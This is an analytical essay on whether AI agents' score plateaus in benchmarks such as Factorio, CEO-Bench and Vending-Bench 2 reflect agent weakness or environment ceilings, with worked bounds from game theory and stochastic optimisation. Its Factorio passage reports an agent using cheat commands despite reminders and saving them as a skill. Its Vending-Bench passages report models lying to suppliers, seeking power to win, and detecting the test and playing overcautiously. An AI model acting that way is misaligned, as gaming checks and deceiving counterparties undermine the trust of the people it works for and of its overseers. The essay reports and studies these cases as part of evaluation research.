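V = (value of ingredients) × 1.025^(n − 2) + ln(e + 1) × √(base cost of ingredients)

where n is the number of ingredients and e is the energy the recipe requires.

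Suppose a hypothetical part takes two iron ore, one copper ore and one unit of energy. The ore is worth 9.8, the multiplier is 1 because there are two ingredients, and the energy term is about 2.2, so the part is worth about 12.0. Making it adds 12.0 to the score and subtracts 9.8 for the ore, a net gain of 2.2. Each further stage of processing adds another margin. In one factory that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built, the raw materials alone would have scored 224, and turning them into plastic brought the score to 352.

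Much larger gains are possible if the player turns goods into more machines. One good mine left alone gives a steady output, but using that output to build more drills and furnaces makes the next expansion faster. A small improvement in the growth rate then makes a big difference by the end. A factory that doubles in size every 500 steps is 1,024 times as large after 5,000 steps, while one that doubles every 400 steps is about 5,800 times as large.

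Research works in a similar way. It uses up goods at first but unlocks faster machines and bonuses to output, and some technologies can be improved indefinitely. Each tier of research takes roughly twice as many goods as the one before. A factory of constant size would therefore need about twice as long for each new tier, while one that keeps doubling in size could advance at a steady pace. Hopkins and colleagues say output ranges from about 30 resources per minute early in the game to millions per second in the most advanced factories.

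### What agents have built so far

Hopkins and colleagues tested six language models in open play, with eight runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest median score, 293,206, while Llama-3.3-70B had a median of 54,998. Launching a rocket, the usual goal of the game, takes about 10 million units of raw materials. Valued at ore prices, those materials would be worth around 30 million points, roughly 100 times Claude's score.

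Claude was the only model that consistently invested in research. Around step 3,000 it began to use electric mining drills, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Hopkins and colleagues cite this as an example of research paying off. However, Claude gained about 50 points per step over the last 2,000 steps, compared with an average of 67 over the first 3,000. These figures are rounded, and steps can take different amounts of game time, but they suggest that even the best agent achieved hardly any of the compounding growth that the environment rewards.

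Other runs stopped gaining points. GPT-4o once called the same function incorrectly for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time. Agents also placed machines too close together, left no room for connections, or checked that each machine was running without noticing that the whole layout couldn't work.

These plateaus came from the agents. Hopkins and colleagues themselves outperformed the models in the same amount of game time, and they confirmed that each step toward a rocket can be reached from the previous one. But they did not collect formal human scores, and they don't know whether a person who could act only through programs could launch a rocket in a reasonable time.

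The release notes for version 0.3.0 of the Factorio Learning Environment give lab-play results for the strongest models of September 2025. For the first time, models completed some tasks in the harder half. Many of them carried materials between machines and stored goods in chests instead of building a fully automatic production line. This was enough for a target of 16 items per minute, but it would fail at a much higher one. The fixed target caps the score, so progress on these tasks may not lead to much larger factories in open play.

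A longer run in *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got further into the technology tree. It used a harness that lets a model save notes and programs and delegate work to other instances of itself. Over seven days, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 24 of 196 technologies and 71% of another, with no signs of stalling. It produced 23.4 million output tokens, about seven times as many as Hopkins and colleagues list for all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's open-play runs. This single run has no reported production score, so it can't be placed on the 2025 scale. It suggests, though, that a newer agent with a much larger budget had not reached a plateau when the run ended.

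A different kind of agent had trouble with layouts too. *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) presents a fast simulator in the style of Factorio, with the fixed goal of building a rocket in a limited time. Agents trained with PPO, in runs of up to a billion steps, learned to gather resources, craft machines and place them on the map, but not to arrange the machines so that they worked together.

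### Simulated businesses

Money is another natural choice for an uncapped score. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025), the player runs a simulated amusement park and tries to maximize its value. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and simulated guests then spend the day in the park. An easy game lasts 50 days. A medium game lasts 100 and adds research, which the player must plan well in advance.

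Expert human players outperformed the AI systems by a factor of 11.4 in the easy game and 15.3 in the medium one. The best model reached 8.8% of the human upper bound, so the environment's ceiling was not what held the agents back. Some of the gap may come from the harness, which showed the language models only the last five states and actions, while a person can remember the whole game. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute the wider gap in the medium game to weak long-term planning, but a longer game also gives the experts more time to build on an early advantage.

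*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a more demanding business simulation, in which language models run a software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, develops the product and negotiates with large customers. It can't see what customers want or when competitors will improve, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Spending also takes a long time to pay off, whereas in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, profits build up fairly steadily.

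Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 runs |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported |

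Using the best run makes the top models look more reliable than they are. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million. Headroom depends on this average, so the model has more room to improve than its best run suggests.

The rule-based program follows a fixed plan without a language model. It keeps its prices constant, concentrates on one group of customers, and adjusts its computing capacity to recent usage. Its result shows that the models had not reached the maximum possible cash. It is weaker evidence of how easy the task is, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program and reported the best one, using the same random seed as in the models' tests. The program also takes the best advertising channel from the simulator's own settings, while the models have to work it out from data.

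### Limits that an uncapped score can hide

All of these environments have a fixed duration, which limits how much an investment can earn before the run ends. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent spent money on advertising, development and capacity. If the run had ended on day 30, the strategy that eventually earned $12.6 million would have looked like a failure.

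Chen and colleagues also tested a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting cash. They conclude that most models are weak even at pursuing short-term goals. That may be right, but nobody has shown how much a perfect player could earn in 50 days. A shorter run requires less planning, but it also lowers V*, perhaps to little more than the starting cash.

A fixed end date also affects which strategies score well. The score in CEO-Bench counts only cash, so a company with thousands of loyal customers on day 500 gets no credit for what they would pay later. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Claude Fable 5 kept its customer base into the final week. Their scores are close, although the two companies would have very different prospects if they continued after day 500.

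Demand can run out as well. CEO-Bench has 26 groups of customers, each with a limited size. The simulator multiplies the expected number of new customers in a group by

D = max(0, D₀ − (N / capacity)^ν),

where N is the number of customers the company already has in that group, and D₀ and ν are constants. As N grows, the same advertising brings in fewer people, and once D reaches zero it brings in nobody. Capacity grows over time, but an agent that had won every group would still find its income levelling off, however good its decisions were. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company serving the whole market could finish with $2.2 billion. The best model earned less than 1% of that, so finite demand overall is unlikely to explain its result, although individual groups could fill up much sooner.

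Limits on actions can matter earlier. In the easy amusement park game, an agent gets only 50 actions and has to fit the park on a 20-by-20 grid. In Factorio, an agent gets 5,000 steps. The 2025 version of the Factorio environment also lacked full support for trains and logistics robots. Human players use train networks to connect the largest factories, so the ceiling of this test may be well below that of the original game.

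A small context window doesn't lower V*, but it can hold back every model that uses the same harness. In the original Factorio tests, the harness compressed everything more than 32 steps old into a report of 1,024 tokens. By step 4,000, an agent could learn about most of its earlier work only from that report, from variables it had saved, or by inspecting the factory again. If several models levelled off with this harness, the memory limit could be the cause.

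The CEO-Bench harness clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Chen and colleagues chose this design after other harnesses failed to manage context reliably over 500 days. They also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which are designed mainly for programming. With these harnesses, both agents took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The market was the same, so weaker demand can't explain the lower scores.

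### Points without progress in NetHack

An uncapped score can also have the opposite fault and keep rising when the agent is getting no closer to its goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, for example, the player wins by descending through dozens of floors, finding an amulet and escaping with it, and a single death usually ends the game. But the game also awards points, and AI researchers commonly used these to measure success.

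Players earn points for defeating monsters, and new monsters keep appearing even on the easy floors. A cautious agent can therefore stay near the entrance and collect points for a long time, while one that goes deeper and dies may finish with fewer. If successive agents only became better at surviving on the first few floors, their scores would rise steadily even though they were getting no closer to the amulet.

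Similar problems can occur in Factorio. During one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand. The production score counts the chests even if the factory has no use for them. In another run, Karten and colleagues found that an agent had discovered commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat and saved the trick as a reusable skill. Its output could then rise without any improvement in the factory.

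*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), a suite of six games for testing language models, replaces NetHack's points with a measure based on human games. An agent's progression depends on how often human players who reached the same dungeon level went on to win, and how often those who reached the same experience level did. The higher of the two percentages is the agent's progression. Under this measure, defeating more monsters helps only if it raises the experience level, and each new level requires more experience than the last.

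By this measure, the best language model of 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. Seven of the 13 models tested on text alone scored zero. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro with images, reached the third dungeon level and experience level 4. These results show how early in the game models of that time failed, but they are too old to show how current models perform.

The measure gives an agent the same credit as a human for reaching the tenth level. Human players who get that far are usually strong enough to survive there, but an agent might simply have run down every staircase it found and have almost no chance of winning. Beginners also rarely win NetHack, so the percentages for the early levels are all close to zero. An agent could become much better at the first few levels while its progression hardly changed.

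### How the choice of scale changes the curve

The same results can look like a plateau on one scale and rapid growth on another. Suppose four generations of an agent score 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The table gives the height of each point on three 100-millimetre-tall charts.

| Score | Raw units, axis from 0 to 8,000 | Logarithms, axis from 1,000 to 8,000 | Share of a 100,000 target, axis from 0% to 100% |
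|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 mm | 0 mm | 1 mm |
| 2,000 | 25 mm | 33 mm | 2 mm |
| 4,000 | 50 mm | 67 mm | 4 mm |
| 8,000 | 100 mm | 100 mm | 8 mm |

In raw units, progress seems to accelerate. On the logarithmic chart, it is a straight line, because equal distances represent equal ratios and every generation doubles the score. If the doubling continued, the agents would pass the target after four more generations, but the points on the last chart stay near the bottom, so a reader might think the agents had stalled at a low level.

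A logarithmic scale can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. If successive generations scored 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, the gain would be the same each time. But on a 100-millimetre logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 4,000, those scores would be at 0, 50, 79 and 100 millimetres, so the curve would appear to level off. Similarly, if a company's earnings rise by $1,000 each year, its percentage growth slows while the yearly increase stays the same.

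The results from Factorio also depend on the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's production score was 5.3 times that of Llama-3.3-70B, but Claude reached 28 milestones and Llama reached 26. A milestone is a new type of item or a new technology, so building 20 more furnaces adds output without adding a milestone.

Hopkins and colleagues plot the production score with logarithms on both axes, which makes it easier to compare models whose scores differ widely but also compresses the later part of each run. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 5,000, the second half of the run takes up about 8% of the width. An agent that gained nothing in that half would show a short flat stretch at the end.

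The right scale depends on the question. A logarithmic scale suits comparisons of growth rates, while raw units show how much more a factory produced. A share of a target is useful if the target is meaningful, such as the amount needed to launch a rocket. Exactly equal scores look flat on all of these scales, but the choice of scale can greatly change how large a small difference looks.

### Measuring a score by the compute it requires

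In *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) proposed a scale called intrinsic performance that doesn't depend on the game's own units. It replaces an agent's score with the least computation needed to train a model from a given family to that score.

To calculate intrinsic performance, researchers train models of several sizes and find the smallest amount of compute that any of them used to reach each score. Suppose that amount is 1 unit for 80 points, 10 units for 88 points, and 100 units for 90 points. The gain from 88 to 90 is much smaller than the gain from 80 to 88, but both are tenfold increases in intrinsic performance, so the apparent slowdown doesn't show up on that measure.

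That alone isn't a discovery, because the scale is defined so that the best use of compute always gives a straight line. What Hilton and colleagues found by experiment is that intrinsic performance also depends in a regular way on model size and experience. They tested this in several environments, including simple video games and a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. Their formula is

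I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the size of the model, and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to each environment. If the model is too small, the term with N dominates, and further training barely improves the result. A larger model would then do better with the same amount of experience. The formula can therefore help to identify one kind of agent limit.

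Intrinsic performance can't distinguish between agents with equal scores, so it can't show progress beyond a scoring ceiling. If the score is at V*, no higher score is possible, so there is no further compute requirement to measure. If the score rewards the wrong thing, such as killing easy monsters in NetHack, intrinsic performance measures the compute needed to collect points rather than to make progress.

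The result also depends on the training method. In Craftax-Classic, for example, SCALAR found diamonds more often than PPO, even when PPO had trained for 100 times as many steps. A high value of intrinsic performance therefore means only that a score took a lot of compute with the models and methods the researchers tried, and another method may need much less.

Most importantly, the compute needed for an improvement doesn't measure its value. In the invented farming economy, if the last available point took 100 times as much compute, intrinsic performance would rise a hundredfold while the farm's income rose by about 1%. In Factorio, an agent given a similar increase in compute might learn to build automatic production lines and multiply its output many times over. Intrinsic performance would be the same in both cases, so we have to look at the goods or the money to judge the value of the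 improvement.

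## Estimating the best attainable score

Every policy satisfies V(policy) ≤ V*, where V* is the best attainable score, so each policy that someone tests gives a lower bound on V*. A policy that beats the old best score proves that the environment's ceiling is higher than that score. To show that a plateau lies at the ceiling, researchers need an upper bound, a figure that no policy can exceed, and they can't get one just by testing more agents, however many fail to improve on the best score.

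Agents' failures to exceed a score are better evidence of a limit when their methods differ, because similar agents may share a weakness. In Craftax-Classic, for example, SCALAR reached a diamond rate of 88%, although more conventional agents stuck below 50% would have made 50% look like the limit.

Lower bounds also need care, because a lucky result can exceed V*. The top average on a long leaderboard may exceed it too if each entry averages only a few runs, since the top agent was probably lucky as well as good. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning that agent with new random seeds and counting only the new runs.

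### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 is a useful test case because its developer, Andon Labs, has estimated how much a good player could earn. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced the first version, *Vending-Bench*, to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly over a very long task. Each part of the job is simple, but they found that agents often got worse at it as the simulation went on.

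According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, an agent in the benchmark starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and moves delivered goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

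Andon Labs also made the business less predictable than in the first version. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they promised, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close down, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good player has to run it down in the final weeks. The agent's instructions include this rule, so a low score is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the goal.

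GPT-6 Astra was first on the September 2026 leaderboard. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models later that month. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report by a Chinese technology outlet, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead by mid-November. The table's last two columns are calculated from the balances.

| Model | Average final balance | Profit per day | Share of $63,000 |
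|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $44 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $25 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 | 15% |

The top three models' scores are within 15% of one another, and the gap between the first two is smaller than Andon Labs' ±$1,074 margin for Astra. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of Astra's score at about an eighth of the cost ($104 a run, compared with $810). Someone who saw only these results might conclude that a better model would earn little more.

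Over a longer period, there is no plateau. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the successive best scores up to September and found that they rose by about $822 a month. But if scores stopped rising near $16,000, we could not explain why without knowing how much more money the machine could make.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy would make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 over the year. Multiplying the two figures gives $62,212, and adding the $500 starting balance brings the total to about $62,700. Andon Labs assumes that the player stocks the best product, buys it at half price, and uses about sixty days of sales to work out how to run the machine well.

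No model has come near this figure. Andon Labs calculated it rather than reaching it in a run, so it isn't a proven lower bound on the best attainable score. It isn't an upper bound either, because a player who found a better product or a cheaper supplier could earn more. In CEO-Bench, the rule-based program that finished with $15.8 million ran the company in the simulator. Andon Labs could test its estimate the same way, by writing the strategy as a program and running it for a few simulated years.

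Until someone does that, we can see how much the total depends on each assumption. The sixty days of analysis matter least, since the player would still make about $50,000 even if the analysis took twice as long. If the simulator uses the same demand figures in every run, V* doesn't have to include this delay, because one possible policy is to stock the best product from the first day. V* covers every policy, even one that a player could find only through luck or inside knowledge. Stocking that product all year at $206 a day would make about $75,000.

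Half-price supply matters more, and its effect depends on the normal cost of the goods. If an item sells for $4 and normally costs $2, halving the cost raises the profit on each sale from $2 to $3, so removing the discount reduces the daily profit by a third. If the item normally costs $3, the profit rises from $1 to $2.50, and removing the discount reduces the daily profit by 60%.

| Assumptions | Profit per day | Selling days | Total profit |
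|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' estimate | $206 | 302 | $62,200 |
| No time needed for analysis | $206 | 365 | $75,200 |
| About 120 days of analysis | $206 | 245 | $50,500 |
| No discount, goods cost half the selling price | $137 | 302 | $41,500 |
| No discount, goods cost three quarters of the selling price | $82 | 302 | $24,900 |
| No discount, goods cost three quarters of the selling price, and about 120 days of analysis | $82 | 245 | $20,200 |

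These figures keep the selling price and the number of sales fixed. A real player would adjust both if its costs changed, so the losses would be somewhat smaller.

Getting goods at half price may be easy if the starting point is an overcharging supplier's first quote, but impossible if it is an honest supplier's lowest offer. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, a saving of 26%. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, missed the wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Better bargaining helps, but these cases don't show that a player could regularly pay half price.

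The choice of product is the hardest assumption to check. The estimate is too low if a better product is available than the best one the models have tried. But it may also be too high, because a machine full of the best-selling snack earns more only until everyone who wants that snack has bought one. A product that sells well in July may also sell badly in January, so the $206 a day is right only if the sales figure behind it matches the average over the year.

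Even the most pessimistic row of the table is above Gemini 4 Carbon's result. But if the number of sales were also half what Andon Labs assumes, the total would fall to about $10,000, which several models have already beaten. The estimate is a good reason to expect a lot of headroom in Vending-Bench 2, but it doesn't establish how much.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, goes further. It describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. However, the figure is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good player could do, and nobody has shown that a skilled human would earn that much. In the original Vending-Bench, the single human participant ended with $844. This doesn't refute the estimate, because human records are only lower bounds and the two versions differ in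 their suppliers, planning tools and scoring.

### When a newer model earns less

Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. The rules were the same for all of these models, so V* had not fallen, and the later models must have played differently. Other models have since earned more, so progress seems to have stopped or reversed only if we look at this series alone.

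Part of the difference may be that some models are less willing to deceive. Andon Labs found no cases in which Opus 4.8 lied or sought power to win, as earlier Claude models had done, and it presented the result as better alignment with worse performance. The rules of the simulation don't forbid lying to suppliers, so V* takes into account policies that lie, and the best honest policy might earn less than V*.

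But honesty can't explain all of the low scores. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it earned more than GPT-6 Sol, which did. An honest agent can therefore average about $15,500, well above what Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.5 made.

新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled from the original paper that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. This knowledge should have helped, but the model suspected that supplier closures and customer complaints were part of a trap, and it avoided risks. Andon Labs says this caution only partly explains its low score.

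The final balance shows none of this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, also notes that, in business simulations generally, final outcomes alone explain little about why agents succeed or fail. It adds that newer evaluations also record progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Such records can help explain an agent's headroom, but the amount of headroom still depends on V*.

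### Hex, a game with a known ceiling

In some games, researchers can calculate the best possible result exactly. They start from the final positions, mark each one as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backward. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. When researchers reach the opening position, they have solved the game. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play ends in a draw.

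Solving a game gives both the upper and lower bounds on the best attainable score. In noughts and crosses, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw, so a draw is the best attainable result against a perfect opponent. The opponent is part of the environment, so a weaker opponent raises the environment ceiling. Against one who moves at random, the ceiling is much higher because a good player wins most games.

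Hex is a more demanding example. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. A game can't end in a draw. The first player always wins with perfect play, and a short argument proves this without calculation. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a token anywhere and then follow that strategy as though playing second. The extra token could never hurt, so both players would win, which is impossible.

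Because the first player has an advantage, two perfect players who take turns going first each win half their games. V* against a perfect opponent is therefore a 50% win rate. Researchers can compute perfect play on small boards.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex to study how strength depends on the amount of computation. He trained agents with AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. A search through possible moves improves on the network's suggestions, and the network learns from the resulting games.

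Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, in which equal differences correspond to equal odds of winning. On the usual scale, the stronger player's expected win rate is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 400 to winning about 91%.

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the ratings by about the same number of points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this gain was the same on boards of different sizes, and that Neumann and Gros later found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago. In Jones's experiments, the ratings stopped rising when the agents reached perfect play.

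Jones could tell that the plateau in Hex was the environment's ceiling because he had a standard for perfect play that didn't come from his own agents. If he had only compared the agents with one another, he couldn't have ruled out a shared weakness. Agents that learn from their own games may all miss the same kind of attack, and their ratings would then level off together even though a perfect player would still beat them.

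The plateau also did not mean that AlphaZero had reached its own limit. Perfect play requires more compute on a larger board, so training that is more than enough for a small board may leave an agent well short of the ceiling on a large one.

### The stocking problem

Chance makes it harder to find an upper bound on the score, because even a perfect player's choices will sometimes turn out badly. A small stocking problem illustrates this.

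Each morning an agent buys some items for $1 each and offers them for $3. Either 5 or 15 customers come, with equal probability, and each wants one item. Leftovers are worthless, and nothing the agent sees in the morning helps it predict how many customers will come. If it stocks q items and demand is D, its profit is

3 × min(q, D) − q.

| Items in stock | Profit if demand is 5 | Profit if demand is 15 | Average profit |
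|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 9 | $6 | $18 | $12 |
| 13 | $2 | $26 | $14 |
| 15 | $0 | $30 | $15 |

Between 5 and 15 items, each extra item costs $1 and has an even chance of selling for $3, so it adds 50 cents on average. Each item beyond 15 loses $1. The best policy is to stock 15 every day, so V* is $15 a day, even though this policy earns nothing on half the days.

A clairvoyant who knows each day's demand in advance would stock 5 items on quiet days and earn $10, and stock 15 on busy days and earn $30, for an average of $20. No ordinary policy can average more, because the clairvoyant could always copy its choices. This upper bound of $20 is called a perfect-information bound.

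An agent that stocks 9 items a day earns $12, which leaves $3 of headroom below the best attainable score of $15. The clairvoyant earns $20, but the extra $5 comes from knowing the future, and no amount of skill can earn it without a forecast. If successive agents levelled off at $15, they would already be playing perfectly, but a researcher who took $20 for the ceiling would call this an agent limit and look for a missing skill.

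The bound can still be useful. It rules out claims that a better agent would earn $25 a day, and it's tighter than the simplest upper bound of $30, which assumes that 15 customers come every day. If an agent averaged $19.50 in some other environment with a perfect-information bound of $20, that would prove its average was close to the best attainable score. A large gap between the score and the bound is harder to interpret, because the agent may be weak or the bound may be loose.

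### Charging the clairvoyant for hindsight

In 2010, Brown, Smith and Sun published a method for tightening such bounds. As *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains it, the player may use information about the future but is penalized for doing so. They called this an information relaxation because it relaxes the rule that a player can act only on what it has already seen.

The penalty has to be fair to ordinary players. If z is the penalty, its average must be zero or less for every policy that doesn't look ahead. Any such penalty gives a valid upper bound:

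V* ≤ E[ max (reward − z) ],

where the clairvoyant chooses the best actions separately for each possible future. The proof has two steps. Subtracting z can't lower the best ordinary policy's average, because its average penalty is at most zero. And the clairvoyant, who pays by the same rule, can always choose the same actions as that policy or better ones.

In the stocking problem, a fair penalty is the part of each day's profit that came from luck:

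z = actual profit − average profit for the same stock.

Someone who stocks 15 items without knowing the demand pays a $15 penalty on busy days and gets $15 back on quiet ones, so the penalty averages to zero. The clairvoyant faces the same penalty rule. After the penalty, stocking 5 items is worth $10, stocking 9 is worth $12, and stocking 15 is worth $15, whatever the demand. Knowing the demand in advance no longer helps, so the clairvoyant also stocks 15 every day, and the bound falls from $20 to $15.

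Choosing this penalty required knowing the average profit for every stock level, which is enough to solve the problem. In a harder problem, researchers have to estimate those averages, but a rough estimate can still tighten the bound. For example, if they charge only half the penalty, the clairvoyant does best with 5 items on quiet days, earning $10, and with 15 on busy days, earning $22.50 after the charge. The average is $16.25, so the agent that earns $12 has at most $4.25 of headroom.

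When decisions follow one another over many steps, the penalty adds up the luck at each step:

z = Σ ( Wₜ − E[Wₜ] ).

Here Wₜ is the estimated value of what happens at step t, including its effect on later rewards. The average is over everything that could have happened after the same action. With a perfect estimate, the bound equals V*. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) states this result, known as strong duality, and credits it to Brown, Smith and Sun.

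In practice, researchers simulate many possible futures, find the best plan for each with hindsight, subtract the penalties and average the results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reports that in a model of a ride-sharing business, the version without penalties was simple to set up and could be quite effective. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) uses the method to judge a policy. If the policy's average score is close to the bound, it must be nearly optimal.

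Each hindsight plan has to be the best one for its future, or at least come with an upper bound on the best score in that future. If the planner finds only a good plan for each future, the average may fall below V* and no longer be an upper bound. This is a serious obstacle in a game like Minecraft, where finding the best plan would be extremely difficult even if the player knew everything that would happen.

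For Vending-Bench 2, part of the calculation looks manageable. Andon Labs controls the simulator, so it could draw a year of demand, weather and delivery delays and look for the best stocking plan. Negotiation is much harder to include, because a supplier's reply may depend on how an email is worded, and nobody can search every possible email. Andon Labs could avoid the problem by assuming that all goods are free. If it could also limit which products an agent might find and sell, this would give a valid upper bound, though probably a very loose one. A more informative calculation would fix purchase prices at the lowest that any agent has obtained and find the highest balance possible at those prices. The result would be an upper bound only for players who can't negotiate lower prices.

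### Regret and the best agent so far

Regret, the other name for headroom, is the gap between the agent's score and the best policy's. In the stocking problem, the agent that earns $12 a day has a regret of $3 a day, or $300 over 100 days. Some researchers instead compare an agent with the best single choice in hindsight, such as the one stock level that would have earned the most over the whole period. Over many days, that stock level also earns about $15 a day. Comparing the agent with the best choice for each separate day would raise the benchmark to the clairvoyant's $20, so its regret would include money that no agent could earn without knowing the future.

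Outside small problems, V* is unknown, so evaluators often use the best agent found so far in its place. This understates regret. If V(best) is that agent's true average,

V(best) − V(agent) = regret − (V* − V(best)),

so the result is too small by exactly the headroom of the best agent. Suppose the best agent anyone has built for the stocking problem keeps 13 items and earns $14. The $12 agent then seems to be $2 short when it is really $3 short.

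| What the $12 agent is compared with | Daily profit | Apparent headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent so far | $14 | $2 |
| Best policy | $15 | $3 |
| Clairvoyant who pays half the penalty | $16.25 | $4.25 |
| Clairvoyant who pays nothing | $20 | $8 |

If regret is measured against the best agent's score, that agent would seem to have none, whatever its score. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index has the same weakness. Older agents' measured shortfall also grows whenever a new agent takes the lead, although their play hasn't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $9,619 on Vending-Bench 2, fell about $5,900 short of GPT-6 Astra and then about $6,900 short of Gemini 4 Carbon when that model took the lead. If Andon Labs' estimate is right, Sol's shortfall is more than $53,000.

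## Human records and top players as evidence

Large numbers of people have spent decades trying to play some games as well as possible. Their best results are useful lower bounds on what those games allow, but they are less reliable as upper bounds, because a plateau in human records doesn't prove that players are near the ceiling. In at least one famous game, the best players are close to it, and so is any agent that matches them. But in Go, professionals stayed at about the same level for 66 years and then improved.

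### How speedrun records slow down

In a speedrun, a player tries to finish a video game as fast as possible under rules that players have agreed on. Each set of rules for a game forms a category with its own record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied how these records improve in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They started with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, which keeps the leaderboards, and took every category with at least 50 successive records by October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records.

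They asked how the size of an improvement depends on how many records came before it. If Rₜ is the time of record number t, their regression is

log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β × log t + error.

The inner logarithm is roughly the percentage improvement. For example, cutting a run from 100 seconds to 98 gives log(100/98), or about 0.02. Without the error term, the equation says that

log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = A × t^β, where A = e^α.

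This is a power law with a negative exponent, β, so each improvement tends to be smaller than the last. If β = −1, the tenth improvement is a tenth as large as the first. Erdil and Sevilla let α and β differ between categories but assumed that each varies around a common average.

Estimates from the first 50 records in each category gave an average β of −0.934, with a 95% interval from −1.011 to −0.858. The average α was −2.484, so A is about 0.083 and the first improvement is typically around 8%.

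To find where the records are heading, we have to add up all the future improvements. Erdil and Sevilla approximated the sum with an integral:

log R_T = log R₁ − A × (T^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1).

If β is greater than −1, T^(β+1) keeps growing with the number of records T, so the predicted time falls toward zero. If β is less than −1, T^(β+1) shrinks toward zero instead, and the time approaches a positive floor:

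floor = R₁ × exp( A / (β + 1) ).

At exactly −1, the formula changes slightly, but the time still falls toward zero. This happens for the same reason that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on eventually passes any number, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never reaches 2.

The interval for the average β includes −1, so the data don't show whether the typical category has a positive floor. The table applies the formula with the average α and several values of β. All times are percentages of the first record.

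| β | 50th record | 1,000th record | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.934 | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| −1.011 | 73% | 57% | 0.05% |
| −1.1 | 76% | 66% | 43% |

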